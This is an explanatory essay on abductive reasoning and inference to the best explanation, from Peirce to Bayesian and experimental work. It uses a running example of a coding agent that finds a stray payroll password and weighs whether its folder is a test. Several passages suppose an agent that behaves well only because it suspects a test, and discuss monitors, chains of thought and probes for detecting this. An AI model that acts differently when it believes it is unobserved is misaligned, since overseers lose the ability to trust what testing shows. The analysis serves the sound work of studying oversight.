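# Whether AI models infer the best explanation, and what this means for overseeing them

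## What abduction is, and what a language model does

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when a doctor hears a cough and thinks of pneumonia. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named this kind of reasoning and classed it as a third form of inference, alongside deduction and induction. Since the 1960s philosophers have paid more attention to a related but bolder form, inference to the best explanation (IBE), in which the reasoner accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often write explanations. Researchers disagree about whether the models reach them by abduction, by IBE, or by some process that merely produces similar text. The answer matters to the people who supervise these systems because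 a model can also try to explain its own situation.

Suppose that a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run commands, has the routine job of repairing the script that exports a firm's payroll. In the project folder, the configuration file gives the firm's name as "Example Corp", and a text file contains the administrator's password for the payroll database. The job doesn't require the password. Both facts are odd, and they have several possible explanations. The firm may be real, and somebody careless may have copied the configuration from a tutorial without changing the name and left the password in the folder. The folder may be a teaching demo with no real data behind it. A security team may have planted the password as bait for intruders. Or an AI developer may have built the project to test whether the agent would use a password that nobody had told it to use.

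### Deduction, induction and hypothesis

True premises guarantee a true conclusion in deduction, but not in induction or abduction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Igor Douven writes that an induction rests only on observed frequencies, while an abduction appeals, openly or tacitly, to how well something would explain the evidence. Suppose 96 of the last hundred folders with a placeholder company name were tests. If the agent concludes from that tally alone that this folder is probably a test, it has made an induction. It has made an abduction if it reaches that conclusion because a test would explain the name and the password together, even if the tally also played a part.

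New evidence can undo an abduction without showing any of its premises false. In Douven's example, two friends who had fallen out badly are seen jogging together. The obvious explanation is that they have made up, until we learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle. Likewise, if the Example Corp folder turned out to hold eleven years of edits, with three engineers arguing in the comments, it would be much less plausible that somebody had built it as a test.

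Peirce first distinguished deduction, induction and abduction by rearranging the parts of a syllogism. His 1878 example, reproduced in Paavola's *Abduction Through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic* (2004), uses a bag of white beans. Deduction goes from a rule (all the beans in the bag are white) and a case (these beans came from the bag) to a result (these beans are white). Induction goes from the case and the result to the rule. Abduction, which Peirce then called "hypothesis", goes from the rule and the result to the case. The beans on the table are white, so they came from that bag. With a kit of ready-made test folders in place of the bag, the three arguments look like this.

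| | Deduction | Induction | Hypothesis (abduction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Every folder in the kit names "Example Corp". This folder is from the kit. | These folders are from the kit. They all name "Example Corp". | Every folder in the kit names "Example Corp". This folder names "Example Corp". |
| Conclusion | This folder names "Example Corp". | Every folder in the kit names "Example Corp". | This folder is from the kit. |

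The last column would be a fallacy if read as a deduction, since tutorials use the name too. Peirce knew this and called hypothesis a weak kind of argument. The scheme also requires the reasoner to already know the rule about the kit, a limitation that bothered him more over time. Paavola points out that the early account concerns how strongly the premises support the conclusion and doesn't address where new ideas come from. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce recalled that he first conceived of abduction through the rearranged syllogism. He said he had since dropped it from his introductory presentation because it conveyed little to people who hadn't studied syllogisms very deeply. He also admitted that in an earlier paper he had been so preoccupied with induction that he confused abduction with a type of induction.

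### Peirce's later account

From about the 1890s Peirce treated abduction as the opening stage of an inquiry. Abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction works out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were, and induction checks those consequences against experience. His lectures of 1903 contain the formula that nearly every later author starts from. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
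> If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
> So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Here C is the password in plain view, and A is the hypothesis that the folder is a test. Payroll folders don't usually have passwords in plain view, but a test of whether an agent misuses passwords would have to include one. So there is reason to suspect that the folder is a test.

Peirce meant the conclusion of an abduction to be only a suspicion. In a phrase that Paavola quotes, abduction "merely suggests that something may be". Peirce came to reject his earlier formulations in which the hypothesis came out as probable. He allowed that a reasoner's attitude to the hypothesis could range from a bare question to an irresistible urge to believe, but he did not think that even such an urge made the inference strong. By this standard, an agent that writes "this is a test" and acts accordingly has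 gone well beyond abduction, which supports only "this may be a test".

Peirce held that abduction, though weak, is the only inference that introduces a new idea. Deduction draws out what the premises already contain, and induction tests a hypothesis that someone has already supplied. In a 1903 lecture, *The Three Cotary Propositions*, he said that the abductive suggestion comes "like a flash", but that its elements were in the mind beforehand. The idea is new because the thinker had never dreamed of putting those elements together. So a machine that recombines familiar material may still produce a new idea in Peirce's sense.

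It isn't obvious why the flashes should be any good. A physicist with a strange result could blame the alignment of the planets, or something the dowager empress of China had said a year before. Peirce spoke of "trillions of trillions" of possible hypotheses, of which one is true, yet physicists get close within a dozen guesses or so. He attributed this to an instinct, like the one that makes a newly hatched chick peck at food. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, distinguishes two jobs that Peirce gave this instinct: inventing hypotheses and keeping the wild ones from occurring to us at all. Peirce thought it was wrong more often than right, but right often enough for testing to weed out the errors.

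Peirce offered an anecdote in support, which Paavola (2005) retells in *Peircean abduction*. A thief took Peirce's watch on a boat trip. Peirce had the waiters line up on deck and chatted with each of them, but found no clue. He told himself he must pick someone anyway, turned round, and at once felt sure which man it was, and he was right. Peirce's explanation was that people pick up signs they cannot afterwards specify. He cited experiments he had run with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, in which people detected changes of pressure on their fingertips more often than chance would predict, even though they were not conscious of feeling them.

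One lucky guess about a waiter proves little, and Paavola complains that "instinct" may only name the thing to be explained. In 1883, Peirce himself argued that if hypotheses deserve trust only because the human mind is specially adapted to the universe, then the inference is really a deduction with that adaptation as an unstated premise, and abduction has no validity of its own. He later accepted the adaptation despite this difficulty.

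Instinct leaves the reasoner with several hypotheses to consider, and Peirce chose which to test first on economic grounds. He favored tests that would teach the most for the least money, time, thought and energy. He recommended asking questions that divide the possibilities efficiently, as in the game of twenty questions. He also recommended hypotheses that cover many phenomena, and simple hypotheses whose failure would teach something. Mohammadian stresses that ranking high by these criteria does not make a hypothesis more likely to be true.

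On grounds of economy, the agent should check the Example Corp folder's change history. Reading it takes seconds and shows whether the folder grew over years or someone assembled it recently. Trying the password on the database would show more directly whether the password is real, but it is the one check the agent should not make, because it would be a break-in if the firm exists.

### Frankfurt's objection

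Peirce held that abduction belongs to logic because it has a definite logical form, and that it is the source of new hypotheses. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that reasoning of this form cannot be where a new hypothesis comes from. Hypothesis A already appears in the second line of the schema, so anyone who reasons by the schema must have thought of A before drawing the conclusion. Douven agrees with Frankfurt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Peirce seems to have noticed the problem too, since straight after stating the schema he wrote that nobody can abductively infer A until "its entire content is already present in the premiss".

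Douglas Anderson tried to defend Peirce by separating logical order from order in time. A reasoner might reach the premise and the conclusion at the same instant, so that A comes first logically without coming first in time. Mohammadian grants that this exposes a slip in Frankfurt's wording but does not think it saves the schema, because A could still have occurred to the reasoner earlier by some other route, and Peirce said there was no other route. Hoffmann's version of the objection does not depend on timing. The schema relates A to the surprising fact and to a reason for suspecting A, but it does not describe how anyone thinks of A. For example, the fact that gravity would explain the falling apple does not explain how Newton thought of gravity.

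On a weaker reading, the schema only selects hypotheses worth testing. Frankfurt found support for this reading in Peirce's writings but also rejected it, because infinitely many hypotheses would make a given fact a matter of course, so the schema would not narrow down what to test. Douven replies that Frankfurt's standard is too weak. Frankfurt requires only that a hypothesis entail the fact, and hardly any philosopher of science now thinks that entailment suffices for explanation. If "a matter of course" means that A would satisfactorily explain C, perhaps only a handful of hypotheses qualify. Douven leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether Peirce meant this.

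Scholars have mostly come to distinguish instinct from reasoning in abduction. Mohammadian proposes that abduction has two parts, an instinctive one that produces hypotheses and a rule-governed one that ranks them for testing. Paavola prefers to treat abductive inference and abductive instinct as separate but analogous processes, both of which start from small clues. Neither proposal restores the schema as a source of ideas, and Frankfurt's objection seems correct on that point. The same point applies directly to language models. A model that receives the sentence "if this were a test, the password would be no surprise" and answers "then it may be a test" has done only the easy part, because whoever wrote the sentence had already thought of the hypothesis.

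### From suspecting to accepting

Gilbert Harman's short 1965 paper, "The Inference to the Best Explanation", changed the conclusion of Peirce's argument from a suspicion that a hypothesis is true to a belief that it is. Dellsén (2024) explains in *Abductive Reasoning in Science* that the obstacle to drawing this stronger conclusion is that several incompatible hypotheses will usually explain the same fact. For example, a flame dies in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning substances combine with oxygen explains this, but so does the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. Peirce's schema gives reason to suspect that each theory is true, but they cannot both be true.

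Harman's solution was to make the inference comparative. The reasoner may conclude that a hypothesis is true only if it explains the evidence better than any rival does. Harman said this depends on which hypothesis is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and which explains more. He declined to elaborate, and left the question of what makes one explanation better than another to later philosophers, above all Peter Lipton.

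Even in that rough state, the comparison can rule out bad hypotheses. For example, the statement that the folder names Example Corp, that it contains a password, and that the Moon is hollow entails both observations as surely as any sensible hypothesis does. Dellsén uses statements like this against the hypothetico-deductive model, on which a theory gains support whenever its deduced consequences prove correct. That model has to count the observations as support for the whole statement, hollow Moon included. Harman's rule can reject the statement because it is needlessly complicated and somebody made it up to fit the observations.

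Douven gives the textbook version of abduction: from evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, infer that the candidate that best explains E is true. The rule only selects from the listed candidates, so it cannot supply a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. If the true explanation is not on the list, the rule selects what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the best of a bad lot.

Mohammadian's account of a famous discovery shows how easily this happens. In 1964 and 1965 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not get rid of a faint noise in their antenna. They pointed it at New York, but the city was not hot enough to be the cause. They removed some pigeons and washed away the droppings, but the noise remained. They considered fallout from a nuclear test, but its effect should have faded, and the noise did not. Comparing these candidates more skillfully would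 not have helped, because the actual source, radiation left over from the Big Bang, was not yet among them. They learned of it from a casual conversation.

IBE requires two abilities. *Hypothesis generation* is producing candidate explanations, which some authors call weak abduction. *Hypothesis selection* is choosing the best candidate, which some call strong abduction. A model may have one ability without the other. It might list all the explanations of the Example Corp folder, including the right one, and then choose the wrong one because people most often explain a stray password that way. Another model might choose sensibly from any list it is given, but never come up with bait as an explanation when given only the folder. A multiple-choice test would overstate the second model's ability at IBE, because the test supplies the candidate explanations.

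### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training runs through an enormous body of text and nudges the weights, over and over, so that the token which actually came next receives a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the average value of

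−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the network assigned to it in light of the earlier tokens. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. A confident wrong one costs a great deal.

That formula has no term for explanation, but the training text contains many explanations. For example, a programmer posts an error message on a web page and a stranger replies with the cause. A network that can work out the cause from the message will predict the reply better, so training favours whatever computation does this. Training also favours naming the most common cause regardless of the details, because that lowers the average too. A single correct answer doesn't show which of these produced it, and critics who hold that models only imitate abduction rely on this point. Either way, if a model's guesses are better than chance, the reason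 is its training rather than an instinct like the chick's.

Developers then train the model further with rewards. The model produces complete answers or, if it is an agent, complete sessions of work. A grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or a program that checks whether the repaired script passes its tests. Training agents this way requires practice projects, which need company names and passwords just as real projects do. Another candidate explanation for the Example Corp folder is therefore that it belongs to a training exercise and a grader will score the session.

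Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text token by token like any other, and the answer can draw on it, but the text may not match the computation inside the network. That computation consists of activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes a text. Researchers can record activations but can't interpret them just by looking, so they use probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one piece of information in the activations. To build a probe that distinguishes tests from real projects, they would record activations while a model reads many known examples of each, fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and try it on folders that weren't used to fit it. If it works, the activations carry information that separates tests from real projects. Finding out whether the model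 uses that information takes a different experiment.

An overseer is any person, company or automated grader that trains, tests or monitors a model. A grader may see only the finished payroll script, a monitor may also read the chain of thought, and a researcher inside the company that built the model can run a probe. Suppose the agent repairs the script and leaves the password alone. The overseer could explain this in at least three ways, and the finished script would look the same in each case. The agent may leave other people's passwords alone wherever it finds them. It may have thought the folder was a test, and might have used the password at a firm it believed was real. Or it may never have opened the text file.

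## What makes one explanation better than another

### Loveliness and likeliness

Harman left open what "best" means in inference to the best explanation. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, points out in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000) that it could mean *likeliest* or *loveliest*. The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, while the loveliest is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true.

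An explanation can be almost certainly true and still teach us nothing. One example is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Similarly, nobody could dispute that the payroll password is in the Example Corp folder because somebody or something put it there, but that explanation teaches us nothing either.

Lipton accepts that scientists end up believing the explanation they judge likeliest, but he thinks a theory of inference has to explain how they reach that judgment. Saying that they pick the likeliest explanation is like attributing a great chef's success to the tastiness of the food. Lipton makes the bolder claim that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. They ask which hypothesis would make the most sense of the evidence and take the answer as a sign of which one is true.

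A defender of this claim has to identify what makes an explanation lovely, show that people judge lovely explanations likely, and show that they do so *because* the explanations are lovely. Lipton says an explanation is lovelier if it covers more kinds of phenomena, is more precise, describes a mechanism, unifies facts that seemed unrelated, or simplifies our picture of the world. These virtues are harder to apply than to list. Some philosophers suspect, for example, that simplicity belongs to the wording of a hypothesis and not to the hypothesis itself. The Example Corp folder illustrates why. "It's a test" is a shorter explanation than "Somebody was careless twice", but it requires a developer, a plan, a fake company and a grader, while the longer one requires only an ordinary engineer who made two mistakes.

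### Contrasts, and the two maternity wards

Lipton makes more progress by looking at the questions that explanations answer. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened *rather than* something else, and what counts as a good answer depends on that alternative, which Lipton calls the foil. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith developed paresis, a partial paralysis, when Jones, who never had syphilis, did not, but it doesn't explain why Doe, who also had untreated syphilis, didn't develop paresis too. Roughly, a good explanation cites a cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil.

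Changing the foil can change which explanation of the folder looks best. Carelessness explains well enough why the folder contains a password rather than no password, since engineers often leave passwords where others can find them. It is a worse explanation of why the folder contains the one password that would tempt an agent working on payroll, rather than the password for the office printer. A careless engineer would have left that password only by coincidence, while someone testing the agent's restraint would have chosen it deliberately.

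Lipton's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a Vienna hospital in the 1840s. Semmelweis considered many explanations, including "epidemic influences" in the district, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. All were compatible with the deaths. But almost all the women who caught the fever were in the first of the hospital's two maternity wards, so Semmelweis asked why they caught it there rather than in the second, and rejected every hypothesis that did not identify a difference between the wards. One difference was that medical students, who often came straight from dissecting corpses, examined women only in the first ward. Semmelweis inferred that the students were infecting the women, and had them disinfect their hands. The fever then declined in the first ward, so the hypothesis explained the contrast between before and after disinfection as well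 as the contrast between the wards.

A critic can accept every step of this story and still deny that loveliness played any part in it. John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for the one circumstance that separates cases where an effect occurs from cases where it doesn't, would have led to the same conclusion without mentioning explanation. Lipton grants that the better the explanatory virtues match the marks of a probable hypothesis, the easier it is to say that those marks alone guided the inference. He replies that the rival accounts of inference fail in too many other cases, and that the match itself needs explaining. If scientists select hypotheses for their loveliness, that would explain why the ones they believe are lovely, just as natural selection explains why animals suit their surroundings.

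That last reply is an inference to the best explanation, so it will mostly persuade people who already trust such inferences. The critic can also explain the match differently, at least for some virtues. A precise prediction was less probable beforehand, so by the ordinary rules of probability its success is stronger evidence, whether or not anyone finds it illuminating. Experiments can help to show whether loveliness really guides people's judgments.

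### Hungerford and Voltaire

Even if people do use loveliness as a guide to inference, perhaps they shouldn't. Lipton named two objections of this sort after writers. The Irish novelist Margaret Hungerford wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, and Hungerford's objection is that explanatory beauty is too. Voltaire's *Candide* mocks a philosopher who believes that ours is the best of all possible worlds, and Voltaire's objection is that we have no reason to think ours is the loveliest. Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2010) quotes the sentence in Lipton's book that combines them: subjective loveliness "is no guide to inference", and even if loveliness is objective, "why should it line up with truth?"

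Lipton replies to Hungerford that loveliness does vary with a person's background beliefs, but so does good inference. A security engineer who has planted bait passwords will find bait an illuminating explanation of the folder, and a payroll clerk may not. They also have different evidence, so they ought to reach different conclusions. This reply seems right for people whose beliefs differ, but it doesn't cover two people who share all their beliefs and differ only in taste, for example because one is fond of hidden designs.

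Lipton replies that Voltaire's objection may be an overreaction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no one can show, without circularity, that any method of reasoning from past observations will keep working. If Hume was right, the success of every other method would be just as mysterious as the success of IBE. But Lipton's reply doesn't much help someone who already trusts observed frequencies and wants to know what loveliness adds to them, because that is a different question from Hume's.

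A track record of success would support abduction more. Nineteenth-century astronomers posited an unseen planet as the best explanation of Uranus's odd orbit, and soon found Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers who count such successes as ordinary inductive support for abduction. It also describes Richard Boyd's more ambitious argument that the truth of the theories behind scientific method best explains the method's reliability, and that scientists reached most of those theories by abduction. Critics call this circular. The encyclopedia illustrates the danger with an imaginary community that always infers the *worst* explanation. Its theories fail constantly, and the worst explanation of these failures is that the community's method is reliable, so its members conclude that it is.

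Counting successes avoids the circular reasoning, but a track record is specific to the reasoners and the questions they worked on. The discovery of Neptune is some evidence that astronomers reliably judge explanations in astronomy, but it is no evidence about how well a coding agent judges explanations for a stray password.

### Bayes' theorem and the Example Corp folder

Most philosophers who study evidence now work with probabilities, and the basic tool is Bayes' theorem. Let H₁ to Hₙ be rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and let E be the evidence. Then

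P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / [P(E | H₁) P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) P(Hₙ)].

P(Hᵢ) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | Hᵢ) is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, which is different from Lipton's likeliness. P(Hᵢ | E) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The calculation multiplies each prior by its likelihood and then divides by the sum of these products, so the posteriors add up to one.

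This example uses invented numbers for three hypotheses about the folder. Before the agent opens it, there is a 90% chance that the job comes from a real firm, a 5% chance that it is a test and a 5% chance that it is a tutorial project. Few real firms are careless enough to have both a placeholder name and a stray payroll password, so the likelihood of finding both if the firm is real is only 0.02. Tests contain both fairly often, and tutorials sometimes do.

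| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.48 |
| Real firm, careless staff | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| Tutorial | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.24 |

The evidence has raised the probability of a test from 0.05 to 0.48. A test is now the most probable of the three explanations, and also the loveliest, since one purpose accounts for both the name and the password. Yet its probability is still below one half, so an agent that follows the textbook rule and infers that the best explanation is true will conclude something that is, by its own numbers, slightly more likely to be false. Dellsén counts this among the standing problems for accounts of abduction. The inference could also do harm here, because there is a 29% chance that the password opens a real firm's payroll.

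Bas van Fraassen has argued that there is a deeper conflict between explanation and probability. On his view, a more explanatory theory has to be more informative, which gives it more ways of being false. "A developer built this folder to see whether the agent would use a password it wasn't given" explains more than "this folder is artificial in some way", but cannot be more probable, because the first claim entails the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this holds only where one hypothesis extends another. Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, yet physicists regard Einstein's as the better explanation, and it isn't obvious that it has more ways of being false. Real rival explanations, such as that the folder is a test or that a firm was careless, are usually like these two theories in that neither extends the other.

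Bayes' theorem has no term for explanation, but Lipton and several others argue that loveliness helps us estimate the probabilities the theorem needs. Nobody has counted how many careless firms leave both oddities in one folder, so someone who wants to estimate that figure will ask how well carelessness would explain them. Dellsén similarly treats abductive reasoning as a set of strategies for approximating probabilistic reasoning. Skeptics reply that we should not use Bayesian calculation at all where priors and likelihoods are pure guesswork. That advice is harder to follow in the middle of a job, when an agent has to do something about the password either way.

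### The best of a bad lot

The calculation above assumed that one of the three hypotheses was true. Suppose the agent never thinks of tutorials. Only two products remain, 0.030 and 0.018, so the probability of a test rises to 0.030/0.048, or about 0.63. The agent has moved from "probably not a test" to "probably a test" without learning anything new about the folder, only because it overlooked the tutorial hypothesis.

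If the folder is a tutorial, the agent has chosen the best of a bad lot. Van Fraassen objects that inference to the best explanation would be reliable only if the true explanation were usually among those we had thought of, and we have no right to assume that it is. The list of three explanations omitted the possibility that a security team planted the folder as bait for intruders. Adding that hypothesis with a product of 0.010 lowers the probability of a test to about 0.41.

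Lipton once proposed something like adding "none of the above" to the list, which guarantees that the list contains a truth. But "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so it can hardly compete as an explanation. In Bayesian terms, nobody knows what likelihood to give it. For example, nobody knows how probable a stray password is if the folder is something nobody has thought of.

Other replies weaken the rule. Alan Musgrave and Lipton would let a reasoner infer the best explanation only when it is also good enough, though neither supplied a test for that. Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. This avoids van Fraassen's objection because it compares only the hypotheses on the list, but it is less useful to an agent that has to determine whether a password is real.

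Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017) examines replies that reject the objection. Lipton argued that the objection undermines itself: if we are good enough at ranking hypotheses to find the best in a given set, we must already have the sort of knowledge that tends to put the true one in the set. Jonah Schupbach argued that van Fraassen blames the rule of inferring the best explanation for the quality of the hypotheses people apply it to. Nobody rejects deduction because people sometimes reason from false premises. Schupbach has a point about the rule, but an overseer has to deal with the agent's conclusions, which can be wrong even if the rule is sound. For practical purposes, then, van Fraassen's objection stands, and confidence in the best explanation should depend partly on how hard the reasoner has looked for others.

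### A bonus for the best explanation

Lipton wanted explanation and Bayes' theorem to cooperate. Igor Douven has explored a rule on which they disagree. The reasoner multiplies priors by likelihoods as before, then adds a bonus to the product of whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best, and only then divides by the total:

P*(Hᵢ | E) = [P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) + bᵢ] / Σⱼ [P(E | Hⱼ) P(Hⱼ) + bⱼ],

where b is a small positive number for the best explanation and zero for the rest. With a bonus of 0.01, the product for the test rises from 0.030 to 0.040, the total rises from 0.063 to 0.073, and the probability of a test comes out at about 0.55 instead of 0.48. The bonus has turned the best explanation into one that is more likely than not.

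Van Fraassen objected that anyone who follows such a rule will accept bets that guarantee a loss. The argument, which comes from David Lewis, is called a dynamic Dutch book. Imagine a gambler who reasons by Douven's rule, and a bookmaker who knows this. Before anyone opens the folder, the gambler thinks there is a 0.063 probability that it contains both oddities and, if it does, a 0.476 probability that it is a test. The bookmaker pays the gambler $47.62 for a ticket that pays $100 if the folder is a test. This sale is canceled if the folder doesn't contain both oddities. The bookmaker also sells the gambler, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $7.17 if the folder does contain both. The gambler considers both prices fair.

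If the oddities are absent, the sale of the $100 ticket is cancelled and the gambler has lost 45 cents. If they are present, the gambler applies the bonus, now thinks the folder is 54.79% likely to be a test, and will buy back the $100 ticket for $54.79, which is $7.17 more than it sold for. The small ticket pays the gambler $7.17, which offsets that loss, so the gambler is again down 45 cents, whether or not the folder is a test.

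Douven gives two answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first, which builds on work by Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms, is that a loss in one respect may bring a gain in another. In computer simulations, rules with an explanatory bonus have on average given a high probability to the true hypothesis sooner than Bayes' rule did. The second is that a rule for changing one's mind cannot be incoherent on its own. The gambler loses money because of that rule combined with a policy about which bets to accept, and Douven has described a package of rules that includes an explanatory bonus and is coherent as a whole.

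These answers show that a bonus need not be irrational, but not that it would help with the folder. If the priors and likelihoods in the table are accurate, about 48% of folders with both oddities are tests, so an agent that always puts the chance at 55% is overconfident. A bonus is more attractive when evidence arrives gradually and backing the right hypothesis early is useful, as when a doctor must start treatment before all the results are in.

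### Thagard's network

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard proposed in 1989 that people compare explanations by accepting the set of beliefs that fit together best, without calculating probabilities. He called this the theory of explanatory coherence and wrote a program, ECHO, to show how it could work. Each hypothesis and each piece of evidence is a unit in a network. A positive link joins a hypothesis to whatever it explains, and a negative link joins hypotheses that compete. Evidence also gets some support just for having been observed. When several hypotheses have to work together to explain something, the program divides the strength of the link among them, which puts complicated explanations at a disadvantage.

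The program then repeatedly updates the activation of every unit. Positively linked units raise each other's activation and rivals lower each other's, until the values settle. ECHO accepts the hypotheses that end up with positive activation. In a network for the Example Corp folder, the "test" hypothesis would have a full-strength link to both the name and the password. The "careless firm" hypothesis would need two separate slips, one for each oddity, so "test" would end up with the higher activation.

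ECHO chooses among hypotheses but does not generate them, and a person has to tell it what explains what. In its basic form, it also cannot take into account that 90% of jobs come from real firms. So if people reason as Thagard's theory describes, they should choose the simpler explanation however improbable it is. Lombrozo (2007) tested this prediction in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*.

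### Simple explanations against probable ones

Tania Lombrozo asked American students to diagnose aliens with made-up diseases, which kept the students from relying on medical knowledge. One alien, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Lombrozo asked the students for the most satisfying explanation of Treda's symptoms.

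When people weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease over the pair. When two single diseases could each explain everything and one was more common, 92% chose the more common one. So people value both simplicity and probability.

A second experiment tested simplicity against probability. Each of 144 students learned how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease, and the numbers varied from student to student. They ranged from making the single disease fifteen times as probable as the pair to making the pair ten times as probable as the single disease. In the latter case, 50 aliens had the single disease, 610 had one disease of the pair and 620 had the other. The share of students choosing the single disease fell as it became less probable, which contradicts Thagard's theory. But the share fell much less than it should have, and 39% still chose the single disease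 when the pair was ten times as probable.

Lombrozo found that the students as a group behaved like a Bayesian reasoner who favored the simpler explanation from the start. They gave roughly the right weight to the numbers, but treated the simpler explanation as if it were initially about four times as likely as the alternative, a prior of about 79%. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this preference. Most of the students (69%) correctly solved a separate problem that required multiplying two probabilities, and whether they solved it was not significantly related to which explanation they chose.

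In a third experiment, 108 students saw the cases one screenful at a time instead of reading totals, and 41% chose the single disease even when the odds were ten to one against it. Afterwards they estimated how common each disease was. The single disease had afflicted about 7% of the aliens. When the pair was twice as probable, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 8%. The two groups' estimates for the other two diseases showed no such difference. Lombrozo concludes that committing to the simple explanation distorted students' memory of the evidence for it.

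The preference mostly disappears when people are told the relevant probability. When the pair was one and a half times as probable as the single disease, 61% of students in the second experiment still chose the single disease. When Lombrozo also told students how many aliens had each *pair* of diseases, only 17% did. Merely changing the question from the most "satisfying" explanation to the most "likely" one left the figure at 46%, which was not reliably different from 61%. This is good evidence for a version of Lipton's claim. People seem to use simplicity to estimate probability when they haven't been told the probability.

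People's preference for simple explanations also depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference strongest in problems like Lombrozo's, where either one cause or two could explain two independent effects. It was modest where two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement.

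Loveliness also depends on more than simplicity. Lombrozo describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people how probable it was that the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union. People rated a break that followed a Soviet invasion of Poland as more probable than a break alone. It cannot be, since every break that follows an invasion is also a break, but the invasion supplies a reason. Van Fraassen's warning applies exactly here, because the more informative story explains more and is less probable, yet it strikes people as more probable. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) instead attributes such errors to the way the brain corrects for judging from a handful of imagined cases, with no appeal to explanation.

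### Effects that nobody has checked

A hypothesis may predict things that no one has yet looked for. For example, if the Example Corp folder is a test, there may be a script somewhere that records what the agent does. By Bayes' theorem, an unchecked prediction shouldn't count for or against a hypothesis. Thagard's principle that we should prefer hypotheses that explain more might suggest that it counts in the hypothesis's favor.

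Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, found that people prefer explanations with narrow *latent scope*, meaning those that would account for fewer unobserved effects. Their participants diagnosed the victims of spells. One spell causes lumps and spots, another causes lumps, spots and bumps, and nothing else causes any of these. Daryl has lumps, but we don't know whether Daryl has spots or bumps, so both spells fit what we know equally well. The 30 participants in the first version named the narrower spell as the most satisfying explanation in 72% of their answers and the broader one in 7%.

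When the researchers asked a separate group how likely the unobserved symptoms were, the answers hovered around the middle of the scale, so these participants at least did not take "we don't know" to mean that the symptoms were absent. In another version, the researchers told 26 participants that both spells always had their effects and were equally common, to rule out the possibility that people chose the narrower spell because they assumed it was more common. Participants still chose it 80% of the time. A further 25 participants judged diseases from blood tests, some of which hadn't come back from the laboratory. They rated the narrower disease likelier (0.85 against 0.40, on a scale from −3 to +3), and the stated frequencies of the diseases had no reliable effect on their ratings.

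Later work has made the finding look more modest. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias*, ran six experiments with 2,200 participants and found that only a fraction of them made a genuine error. Many reasonably assumed that an obvious symptom would have been noticed if it were there. The bias also shrank or vanished when participants could answer on a scale that let them rate the two explanations as equally likely. Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The latent scope bias*, replied with two new studies in which 187 people wrote their answers freely. Participants gave the narrower explanation in 55% of answers when asked for the most satisfying explanation and 62% when asked for the most likely one. The researchers also reviewed 44 studies, most of which found the preference. Together, these results suggest that the bias is real on average, varies a good deal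 between people, and is largest when they have to pick one answer.

A bias toward single causes would lead somebody judging the folder to favor the test explanation, but a bias against unchecked predictions would count against it, because a test would involve a lot of machinery that the agent hasn't seen.

### The hypotheses that come to mind

In all these experiments, the participants were given the candidate explanations. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) tries to explain why people reason close to the Bayesian ideal when they are given a list of hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to produce their own. It proposes that people approximate Bayes' theorem by sampling. They think of one hypothesis, then another, and judge how probable each is by how often it comes to mind. This would give the right answer with unlimited samples, but people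 stop after a few because thinking takes time and effort.

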